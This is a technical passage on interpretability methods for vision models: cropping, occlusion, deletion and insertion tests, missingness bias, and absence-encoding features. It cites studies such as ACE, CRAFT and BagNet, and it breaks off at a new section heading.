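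Researchers also have to choose the size of the crop. One position on a 7-by-7 grid corresponds to a 32-pixel square of a 224-pixel image, but its receptive field is much larger. The crop can show just the square, the square with a margin, or the whole receptive field.

### How earlier methods cut their crops

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) ran pictures of six kinds of vehicle through VGG-16, sampled activation vectors at different positions, and grouped similar vectors by k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a set of centres. They called each group a visual concept and displayed it as the patches whose vectors lay closest to the centre, with each patch showing the whole receptive field. At the top of VGG-16, that field covers almost the full height of the image. Patches for the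 top layer looked less alike than those for lower layers, but more alike within their effective receptive fields, so the same concept could look vague or precise depending on the crop.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that cuts up images before the model processes them. ACE takes 50 images of one class and splits each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It pads every segment with grey, stretches it to the model's input size regardless of its proportions, and runs it through the network. It then clusters the resulting activations into 25 groups. In one case, two car windows ended up in the same concept although one was twice as large as the other. Ghorbani and colleagues note that this comparison works best when the network is robust to changes in scale and proportion.

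The grey padding can itself affect the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, therefore replaced the segments with square crops, enlarged to the input size with nothing to fill in. They argue that modern networks train on resized crops anyway, so such inputs are familiar. CRAFT collects the activations of all the crops in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

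$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{T} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space that serves as a concept, and each row of $U$ gives how much of every concept one crop contains. A crop can therefore belong to several concepts at once, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster. To illustrate a concept, CRAFT shows the crops with the highest values in that concept's column of $U$.

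In a test of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions, CRAFT's concepts did better than ACE's. When the classifier had to tell huskies from wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts without heatmaps were 1.38 times as accurate as people with no explanation, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. When it had to tell apart two similar kinds of fox, people were less accurate with either method than with no explanation. The methods also differ in how they find and rank concepts, so CRAFT's square crops may not explain its better scores.

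| Procedure | What the model processes | What changes in the input besides context |
|---|---|---|
| Visual concepts (2015) | A photograph of the whole object | Nothing |
| ACE (2019) | One padded, stretched segment | Scale, proportions, position, padding |
| CRAFT (2023) | One enlarged square crop | Scale, resolution, position |
| SAE patch ranking (current) | The whole photograph | Nothing |

The second column matters for the dispute over local parts because ACE and CRAFT form their concepts from the activations of separate pieces, which the model processes without the rest of the photograph. A feature that needs eyes and a mouth together will be weak or missing in those activations if no piece contains both. Both methods therefore favour concepts that remain detectable after cropping, a bias that patch ranking avoids. Citing ACE or CRAFT results as proof that a model works with local parts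 would be circular.

### A 14-pixel patch enlarged to 224 pixels

Enlarging a crop changes much more than its surroundings. Some transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, divide a 224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In the full photograph, the model turns one patch of the lion's jaws, which is 588 numbers (14 by 14 pixels in three colours), into a single token. If a researcher cuts out that patch and enlarges it to fill the input, each original pixel becomes a block of 16 by 16 pixels. These blocks are wider than the model's patches, so with the simplest kind of enlargement, which just copies pixels, each of the 256 new patches contains at most four colours, and 16 contain only one. Smoother methods blend the blocks but cannot add detail.

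The edge of the lip, which used to fit inside one token, now runs across the whole image as a broad band, and no single token contains its shape. The early feature for L-shaped corners would probably stop firing on an enlarged corner. A researcher might conclude that the feature depends on context, when the cause was the change of scale. A feature for plain reddish areas might fire more than before.

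Enlarging the patch also changes its position, from one place in the grid to all 256. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes early features that fire on particular rows, columns or patches whatever the image contains. If a feature depends partly on position, its activation could change even if the pixels survived intact. The researcher must also decide which of the 256 new activations to compare with the old one. The highest of 256 is more likely to be strong than a single activation, while the average may hide a strong response in one place.

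Repeating the patch at its original size avoids the change of scale. Sixteen copies of a 14-pixel patch fit exactly along each side of the image, so every token starts from the same 588 numbers as the original. But each token is then surrounded by 255 copies of itself, a very unusual context. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that transformers also allow tokens to be left out. The jaws token could keep its scale and position while all the other patches are removed. Attention would then divide its weights between the jaws and the class token instead of among 257 tokens, which could change the activation for reasons unrelated to the lion's face.

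Convolutional networks have a similar problem with scale, because their kernels cover a fixed number of pixels. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in industrial inspection, where the size of a hole can determine whether it counts as a defect. Their method, SPACE, cuts images into squares, selects the squares that matter most to the classifier, and fills the input with copies of each one. They compared it with ACE on a network that distinguished cracked from intact concrete with 99.9% accuracy. For each method, they measured the fraction of a class's images for which moving the activations towards a concept raises the network's score for that class.

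SPACE found one concept in each of two runs, and both showed cracks and scored 1.0. No concept from ACE scored above 0.61, and most of those that contained cracks scored close to 0, as if cracks were evidence against the "cracked" class. A network that is almost always right is unlikely to work that way, so the crops were probably misleading. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and interpolation. They changed all of these at once, along with the clustering and the images used for comparison, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. SPACE also adds seams where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that seams rarely matter in quality control, but this is less certain for photographs of animals, where a seam can cut through a face.

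Grobrügge and colleagues object that ACE distorts the proportions of segments and discards their relative size, and that CRAFT still rescales its crops. Their own method for convolutional networks keeps each segment at its original place and size. It passes a mask through the layers along with the image and removes values that depend only on the hidden area. Strict masking could erase the shape of a small object such as a car tyre, so the first layer uses the unmasked image. In ResNet-50, whose first kernel is seven pixels wide, this exposes a narrow band of context around the segment.

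All of these distortions depend on the size of the crop. A crop half as wide as the image only has to be enlarged to twice its width, and a network trained on resized crops was probably trained on similar inputs. CRAFT's argument about training is much more convincing for such a crop than for one enlarged 16 times.

### What the strongest activations leave out

A feature's strongest patches are not typical of the patches on which it fires. Sharma's test set contained about 1,000 images, or about 49,000 patches, so the top 50 were roughly one patch in a thousand. Suppose the open-mouth feature has an activation of 6 for any open mouth and 10 when eyes and a wrinkled nose surround it. If the collection includes enough roaring animals, they will fill the top 50. The crops will show only mouths, so a reader could not tell from them that the rest of the face contributed. Patches with activations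 near 6 would include yawning and singing mouths that look much the same when cropped, which would suggest that the difference in activation came from outside the crop.

Two of Sharma's features are ambiguous in this way. One fires mostly on the cockpit area of old warplanes, but 78% of its top patches come from one aircraft family, the DHC-1. Another fires mainly on rear landing gear, and all its top patches come from the Boeing 737. This second feature could represent landing gear in general or the 737 as a whole, with its strongest activations where the two overlap. Viewers can notice the problem because Sharma saved the source images, but resolving it would require lower-activation patches that show landing gear on other aircraft and other parts of the 737.

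From 8,192 features, Sharma inspected the 100 whose top patches had the highest average activation, then chose eight for further tests because they were visually interpretable and varied. Those tests used only the top 50 patches. The study therefore shows that part-like features exist in this network, but not how common they are or how they behave when they activate weakly.

Wang and colleagues checked for this effect by displaying the best six patches for a concept next to six drawn at random from the best 500. The two sets often looked very similar for visual concepts, but less so for single channels of the network. By their rough count, 70% of visual concepts were visually consistent, compared with 30% of single channels. Showing only the best six patches would have made the channels look more consistent than they were.

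ACE also removes examples that don't fit. It keeps only the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops clusters that come from just one or a few images. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. The clean-up presumably explains some of this success, so the score is weak evidence of how consistently the network responds to everything in the original cluster. In an appendix to *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues concede that showing the best crops for a concept that is hard to name "might induce some confirmation and selection bias".

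A better sample would include patches from several levels of activation, with no more than one from each image, and some that don't activate the feature. Near misses are especially useful. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that activated on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The positive examples alone fit both "Brazil" and "South America", but the images that didn't activate the feature make "Brazil" the better label.

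### How much a model can do with small patches

Cropping would be a minor concern if most of the useful information in an image were local. The best-known evidence for this comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, so that each position in the last layer depends only on a small square patch of the image. The new network, BagNet, computes evidence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at every position and averages it over the image. The average ignores where the patches are, and no patch can change how the network interprets another.

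With squares 17 pixels wide, BagNet's five highest-scoring answers included the correct class for 80.5% of images, about the same as for AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. BagNet combines evidence from patches all over the image, so these results don't show that a person or a model could recognise the object from a typical crop.

A BagNet feature can also be local without being a part of the labeled object. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. The fingers fit in a small patch, but they are part of the fish's context.

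BagNet had no choice but to work locally, and its success doesn't prove that an unrestricted network does the same. Its accuracy is a lower limit on what local evidence can achieve. Brendel and Bethge found that the class scores of the 33-pixel version had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, but they note that similar scores can come from different processes. They therefore tested ordinary networks directly. If a network simply adds up local evidence, covering several well-separated patches together should change its class score $\ell$ by the sum of the changes from covering each one alone:

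$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\delta_i$ is the change that replaces patch $i$ with its average colour. The equation holds exactly for BagNet when the patches are far enough apart. For other networks, Brendel and Bethge replaced patches covering about a quarter of each image and measured how closely the two sides of the equation agreed. VGG-16 showed little interaction between regions more than 30 pixels apart, but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

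VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on synthetic textures that kept the photographs' local patterns but scrambled their overall shape. People find many of these images hard to recognise. The technique for making the textures does not work for ResNet and DenseNet, two deeper designs, so the result may not extend to them.

Other evidence suggests that local patterns matter in these deeper networks too. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's evidence to choose 100 small squares, covering about an eighth of the image, and masked them in the input to other networks. When they used the 17-pixel BagNet, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.263. Masking squares chosen with four methods that estimate importance from inside ResNet-50 left the probability at 0.379 or more. Ghorbani and colleagues placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random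 on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of the resulting images correctly. However, some of those segments may have contained most of an object, because the coarsest setting cut each photograph into only 15 pieces.

All these experiments measured class scores in convolutional networks. A class score can be nearly a sum of local evidence even if some features combine distant parts, as long as those features have little influence on the score or other evidence can replace them. The results also do not carry over directly to transformers.

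The best support for local features in transformers comes from the early layers, where Han and colleagues also found few non-local features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested curve detectors in the second layer with artificial curves, much as Olah and colleagues had done for InceptionV1. Each detector responded consistently to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles. However, the images contained no objects or scenes.

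Hotspots in deeper layers can look just as local. The animal-forehead feature would produce a consistent set of crops, but the same study attributes such features to the model's use of "broader image context". It did not test whether a forehead alone would activate this one.

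## Testing the crop by covering and revealing parts of the image

A researcher can test whether a hotspot, such as a forehead or an open mouth, is enough to activate a feature by covering the rest of the photograph and running the model again. The reverse test covers the hotspot and leaves everything else visible. The researcher can also run the model on the untouched photograph and on a completely covered one. Comparing the feature's activations on all four images shows how much the hotspot and its context contribute, separately and together.

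The images should come from several levels of activation, since the strongest ones are unusual. For each image, the researcher marks the hotspot by a fixed rule, such as every position with at least half the peak activation, and chooses a *fill* to replace the covered pixels, such as grey, blur or noise. The visible part keeps its original place and size, which avoids the distortions of an enlarged crop. With $z$ for the feature's activation, two ratios describe the result:

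$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{z(\text{hotspot only})}{z(\text{full})} \qquad\qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{z(\text{hotspot removed})}{z(\text{full})}$$

Sufficiency is the share of the activation that remains when the model receives only the hotspot. Necessity is the share that disappears when only the hotspot is missing. Both are close to 1 for a feature that depends only on its hotspot.

Necessity and sufficiency can differ. If a feature needs a mouth and eyes together, covering either one removes most of the activation, so the mouth has high necessity but low sufficiency. Redundant evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a feature activates at the jaws in response to any sign of a lion. The jaws alone activate it, so their sufficiency is high, but their necessity is low because the mane is still visible when they are covered.

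The researcher also has to decide where to read the activation. If the jaws are covered, the feature might stop firing there and start firing over the eyes. The activation at the original position would then drop to zero, while the highest activation anywhere on the map might barely change. It is safest to record both. The raw activations are also worth keeping, because a ratio becomes unstable when the full image barely activates the feature.

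### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They compare the lion feature with a pure mouth detector on the same photograph.

| Hotspot | Context | Lion feature | Mouth detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Visible | Covered | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Covered | Visible | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Covered | Covered | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The lion feature has a sufficiency of 2.4/8.0 = 0.30 and a necessity of 1 − 1.2/8.0 = 0.85. For the mouth detector, both are 0.95. Showing the hotspot alone clearly separates the two features, but a researcher who only covered the hotspot would get 0.85 and 0.95 and might reasonably conclude that both features detect mouths.

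The fourth image makes it possible to calculate the *interaction*, the part of the activation that appears only when hotspot and context are both present:

$$I = z(\text{full}) - z(\text{hotspot only}) - z(\text{context only}) + z(\text{neither})$$

For the lion feature, the interaction is 8.0 − 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.6. Of the total rise of 7.8 from the covered image to the full one, the jaws alone account for 2.2 (28%), the context alone for 1.0 (13%), and the combination for 4.6 (59%). The mouth detector's interaction is 0.2, or 3% of its rise. Brendel and Bethge's test for interactions between patches applied the same logic to class scores.

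A ReLU can produce an interaction even when the contributions of the two regions simply add up. Suppose the hotspot adds 5 to a feature, the context adds 5, and a constant subtracts 2. The full image gives 8 and each part alone gives 3. With neither, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The formula then yields an interaction of 2. Measuring the feature before the ReLU avoids this. The ReLU cannot explain the lion feature's result, because all four of that feature's activations are above zero.

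The interaction also doesn't show which part of the context matters. The 4.6 could come from the eyes and nose, or it could come from the grass. If it comes from the eyes and nose, "roaring face" would be a good label, and the feature would still be a part detector, just for a larger part. To find out, the researcher has to cover or reveal smaller pieces.

### Sliding a cover across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs to see whether a network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. At each position, they recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class. They also recorded the activity, summed over the whole feature map, of the top convolutional layer feature that responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

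In one of three photographs, the strongest feature responded to the face of a Pomeranian dog. Covering the face reduced both the feature's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball. In the other two, the feature and the classifier depended on different parts of the image. On a picture of a car, the feature responded most to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. On a picture of people with a dog, the feature responded to human faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. A test that measures only the network's prediction can therefore give the wrong result for a feature.

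Zeiler and Fergus took the drop in activity as confirmation that their visualisations showed what stimulated the feature. The drop does show that those regions were necessary. But they never presented the dog's face alone, so the experiment did not test whether the face was sufficient to activate the feature.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used the sliding cover to measure receptive fields. They studied two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and one to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random 11-by-11-pixel patch covering a different place. The changes in activation across the copies gave a map of the locations that mattered in that image. They centred these maps on the point where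 the feature fired and averaged them over the images.

In the scene network's last convolutional stage, the average field was 72 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical width of 195, so it covered about 14% of the theoretical area. In the first stage, the two widths were nearly equal, at about 18 and 19 pixels. The figures for the object network were almost the same, so the type of training made little difference to field size.

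These measurements favour small crops, but the method tends to miss context. An 11-pixel patch may cover one of the lion's eyes and leave the other visible, and a feature that can use either eye would hardly change. Averaging across photographs also hides evidence that changes position. If the eyes are above the mouth in one photograph and to the left of it in the next, the average at each location shows only part of their effect.

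*Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), which matches images with activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, still uses a sliding cover. It replaces the hard-edged square with a soft spot that fades pixels towards the average brightness nearby, because a sharp square adds four lines and four corners, which many early features respond to.

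### Removing and restoring pixels in order

A sliding cover tests one place at a time, but Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the image cumulatively. They divided photographs of scenes into segments and repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal least reduced the correct class's score, stopping when the network misclassified the scene. What remains is close to the minimum needed for a correct classification. When they repeated this with segments drawn around labelled objects, the bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images and the bookcase in 96% of the reduced bookstore images.

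*RISE* (2018) introduced the two standard measures of this kind, *deletion* and *insertion*. Both start from a ranking of pixels by importance. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first and plots the class probability as pixels are removed. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly and the area under the curve large.

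Both tests work for a single feature if its activation replaces the class probability, and researchers have run insertion tests on SAE features this way. The simple hotspot test gives one point on each curve. For the lion feature, the insertion curve would begin at 0.2 and reach 2.4 once the jaws were visible. If the curve then jumped to 7.5 when the eyes and nose appeared, the feature would depend on the face. A slow climb over the whole photograph would suggest that the feature depends on more of the scene.

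Some details of the procedure affect the result. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first and also measures how well the model does with only 10% or 20% of the pixels left. Like a crop, these fixed budgets limit how much of the image an explanation may use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of the area. A deletion test with equal steps then removes all the evidence in the first step, so the curve cannot show whether the ranking put that evidence first. The problem is milder in ordinary photographs. One patch in a 14-by-14 grid is 0.5% of the image, so steps of 5% would remove a small hotspot together with much of its surroundings.

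The area under a curve also depends on the ranking, and a poor ranking can make a local feature look dependent on the whole scene. This is a growing concern when comparing methods, because *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce rankings that score well on these measures. Those rankings may be excellent, but their scores are not independent evidence of their quality.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, object to both tests because deletion underestimates a patch's importance when other patches contain similar evidence, and a patch inserted into a blank image can't have the same role it had in the full one. They therefore transfer a patch's internal activations instead of its pixels. The model processes the full photograph, then a blank image. During the second pass, the researchers replace the activations for one patch and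 its immediate neighbours with those from the photograph, through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. The resulting class score measures the patch's importance.

This method's rankings scored higher than those of nine other methods on three of four transformers. For a large CLIP model, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 41.5, compared with 31.0 for the next best method. On the fourth transformer, DeiT3, another method scored higher (35.8 compared with 33.3).

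Transferred activations cannot replace a crop because they already include information from the rest of the photograph, but comparing the two is useful. If the jaws' pixels on a blank background barely activate the lion feature, but the jaws' activations from a middle layer restore it, the token must have received the missing evidence in earlier layers. Izadi and colleagues found that in early layers, patches increasingly attended to other patches of the same object, and that this preference weakened after the middle layers. This suggests that a late feature would contain information gathered first from the object and then from the wider scene.

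### What the model receives in place of the removed pixels

All these tests have the same weakness. The model cannot treat a pixel as missing, so it processes the fill as part of the picture. A grey rectangle over the lion's mouth may reduce a feature's activation because the mouth is hidden or because the rectangle resembles something else.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how large the effect can be. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With a quarter of each image black, most predictions had little to do with the original content. With half black, predictions shifted towards a few classes that look like a pattern of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network's prediction often changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant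 squares first. They call this *missingness bias*.

This problem also affected explanations made with LIME, a popular method that scores regions of an image by switching them on and off in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked most important for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. In a deletion test, LIME's explanations of the network did no better than random ones, because the black squares changed the network's answer so easily that it barely mattered which regions they covered.

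In the hotspot test, sufficiency is more exposed to this problem than necessity. If a hotspot occupies four of 196 patches, the necessity test covers 2% of the image and the sufficiency test covers 98%. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the bias is closely tied to the fraction covered. A low sufficiency score is therefore weaker evidence than a high necessity score, and the sufficiency score of 0.30 in the worked example could partly reflect the model's reaction to a nearly empty image.

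Choosing a better fill helps only to some extent, because each has its own drawbacks.

| Fill | What it does well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Removes everything inside the covered area | Sharp edges, unfamiliar images, a visible outline |
| Blur | Leaves no sharp edges | Colour and rough shape remain |
| Estimate from neighbouring pixels, plus noise | Blends in with the surroundings | Can look unnatural over large areas |
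| Inpainting by an image generator | Looks like a photograph | Can redraw what was removed |
| Part of another photograph | Has natural detail | Brings in new content |
| Dropping tokens | Leaves nothing to process | Works only in transformers and changes the attention weights |

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven fills on a version of ResNet-50. Some produced images much further from normal photographs than others did, and some common ones failed to remove the information efficiently. Inpainting, in which a generator invents plausible content for the gap, avoids strange images but can undo the test by putting back what was removed. For example, if the mouth is removed from a picture of a roaring lion, the generator will probably paint a new one. In one case, two quite different sets of removed pixels led the generator to rebuild the same content, so both received the same deletion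 score.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) is more favourable to inpainting. In its tests, inpainting separated explanation methods from random pixel selection more clearly than plain removal, blurring or average colour did. This separation is useful for ranking methods, but it does not prove that the fill was neutral, because a generator that fills scattered random pixels well and large holes badly might produce the same result.

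The outline of a fill can also reveal what it covers. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* points out that deletion scores may depend on the shape of the removed region and not its content. A grey patch cut exactly along the lion's lips still has the shape of an open mouth. Filling a plain rectangle reveals less, as does using ROAD, which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds noise.

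Changing only the replacement can change how much a crop appears to matter. *VisualNeedle* (2026) secretly replaced the enlarged crops that models requested while answering questions about crowded pictures. GPT-5.4 answered 31.2% of questions correctly with real crops, 8.3% with black images, 11.3% with blurred crops, 12.7% with mosaics and 23.7% with crops from random places. Depending on the replacement, the real crops appear to improve accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points. Some of the random crops contained the right object by chance, and the test measured final answers instead of features, but the measured effect of a hotspot also depends on what replaces it.

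Some researchers have concluded that the problem cannot be managed. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the fill altered both the explanations and the scores used to judge them, and recommended against using the existing methods in practice. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about medical images, where a dark area may itself be a symptom. Even filling gaps with the average of healthy patients' images did not settle which result to trust.

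That seems too pessimistic for testing a single feature. An attribution method has to rank thousands of pixels, and small distortions can reorder them. In a hotspot test, the researcher checks whether an activation of 8.0 falls to about 7.6 or to about 2.4, and many fills may give the same result. The researcher can also cover four patches of grass instead of the jaws to measure how much activation is lost to the cover itself. If the lion feature drops from 8.0 to 7.4, then perhaps 0.6 of the 6.8 lost at the jaws is due to the fill. For sufficiency, the researcher can run the same test on other features from the same layer. If nearly all of them fall to about 0.3 on a grey background, including ones that respond to simple textures, the grey is probably responsible.

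### Remedies that change the model or its output

Jain and colleagues recommend dropping tokens, which needs no fill for the covered area. In their tests, a small transformer kept most of its predictions even after losing large parts of the image, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

Dropping tokens suits the sufficiency test better than the necessity test. The sufficiency test keeps the tokens at the jaws and drops the others, so the researcher can still read the feature at the jaws. The necessity test drops the tokens at the jaws, which leaves no value to read there. The researcher can still check whether the feature fires elsewhere, but measuring its response at the original position requires a fill. The evidence for dropping tokens also comes from class predictions, which could stay the same while individual features changed a great deal.

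The transformer's advantage disappears if the researcher blacks out pixels instead. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to detect brain tumours in scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, its answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

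The first term is how often the model $f$ gives each answer on the covered images $x'$, and the second is how often it gives each answer on the originals $x$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when these frequencies match. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching answers in each direction.

Retraining is another remedy. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, blacked-out squares no longer affected its output excessively, and deletion tests could again distinguish good explanations from random ones. But retraining doesn't help someone explain a feature of the original network, because the retrained network has different weights and the feature may have changed or vanished.

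Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output without changing the model. They multiply the class scores by a matrix and add a constant, both chosen so that the corrected answers for covered images match the model's answers for the originals. This often worked better than more demanding remedies, including changing the transformer to ignore the covered patches. They conclude that the bias is largely superficial, at least for the models they tested.

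The correction acts on class scores, so it doesn't correct the activation of a feature in a middle layer. Adapting it to features would be risky because it learns to make covered images produce the original result. A version for features would learn to restore the activation lost when the mouth is covered, and the necessity test measures that loss.

### Changing pixels outside the highlighted part

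*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) also tests crops, but without removing any of the image. It studies networks whose explanations consist of image parts. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, classifies birds by comparing each position of a photograph with learned reference vectors called prototypes. It shows the user a box around the area that best matches a prototype as the reason for its answer. The image vectors it compares with the prototypes come from a late layer of a convolutional network, so they can depend on pixels outside the box.

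For each photograph in a set covering 200 bird species, Sacha and colleagues found the prototype with the strongest match and drew the usual box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the contents of the box, it would not change. They measure the average relative drop:

$$PAC = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{g_p(x) - g_p(\bar{x})}{g_p(x)}\right]$$

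Here $g_p(x)$ is the strength of the match between prototype $p$ and the original photograph, and $\bar{x}$ is the altered one.

For ProtoPNet, the match fell by 23.7% on average. The box often moved, and on average 13.5 prototypes belonging to other species overtook the original one. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. On a set of car photographs, the match fell by 28.4%. With VGG-16 as the underlying network, which has a smaller receptive field, the drop on birds was only 7.0%.

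These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging changes. Ordinary differences between backgrounds would probably have a smaller effect. The test shows that pixels outside the box can affect the match, so the box doesn't contain everything relevant, but it doesn't measure how much a typical background contributes.

Sacha and colleagues also trained networks to depend less on the surroundings. During training, the network sees each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside the strongest match blacked out, and pays a penalty if the two maps of matches differ. They also cover random rectangles with grey or noise. The results varied with the design, all with ResNet-34 as the underlying network and bird photographs as the test:

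| Design | Drop in match before | Drop in match after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The accuracy figures are for unaltered photographs. The remedy made ProtoPNet's matches almost independent of the surroundings without lowering its accuracy, so the original network didn't need to rely on context for the task. The remedy barely helped ProtoPool, whose box still moved about as much as before. The penalty also lengthens training by about 40%. The random rectangles alone, which add little training time, reduced ProtoPNet's drop to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%.

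Like retraining against missingness bias, the remedy produces a new model whose crops are more reliable, but it gives no reason to trust the old model's crops. It may be a good choice for someone designing a system who can insist on local parts, but it can't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

### Features that respond to something missing

Covering and revealing parts of a photograph can only test what is in it, but some features also depend on what is absent. According to *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a neuron encodes the *absence* of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

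A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept and a positive input from something else. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among red and blue ones. The output for "no green" received a positive signal from red and blue and a negative signal from green. The patches that activated it most showed red and blue pixels, and nothing in them indicated that the output depended on green.

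Top crops never show the concept that suppresses such a neuron, because the images that activate the neuron most are the ones without that concept. Making the crops larger doesn't help. To find the concept, we also have to look at the patches that push the neuron's value lowest before the ReLU. In the toy network, those patches were green.

To see whether full-sized networks do the same, Hesse and colleagues took each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

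| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, pasting a random patch lowered the activation by roughly a tenth, which is the baseline effect of pasting anything at all. The least activating patch lowered it by 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50, although it covered only a corner and left the original evidence mostly visible. The transformer's results point the same way but are less clear, since even the most activating patch slightly reduced its average activation. The test gives one number per image, so it doesn't show whether the patch suppressed the feature at its hotspot or elsewhere on the map.

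Many of the suppressing patches came from similar classes. One channel important for recognising Border Collies responded to their features and was suppressed by the features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. A crop of the collie's snout would be a correct but incomplete explanation of that channel, because it would leave out the suppression.

The omission can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside the lesion. They then used a standard method to stop the networks from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. When they added patches to malignant cases, the networks still got only 17% of them right, because they had learned to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When the researchers also penalised the use of a missing patch as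 evidence, the figure rose to 43%.

The four-image test can hint indirectly at suppression. If covering the context makes a feature fire more strongly, its sufficiency rises above 1, and something in the context was probably suppressing it. But this works only if the suppressing object is in the photograph. Suppose the lion feature responds to roaring and is suppressed by food, which would help distinguish a roar from a bite. A photograph of a roaring lion has no food to cover, so the researcher would have to paste some in to test for this.

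## Tracing an activation back to the pixels behind it

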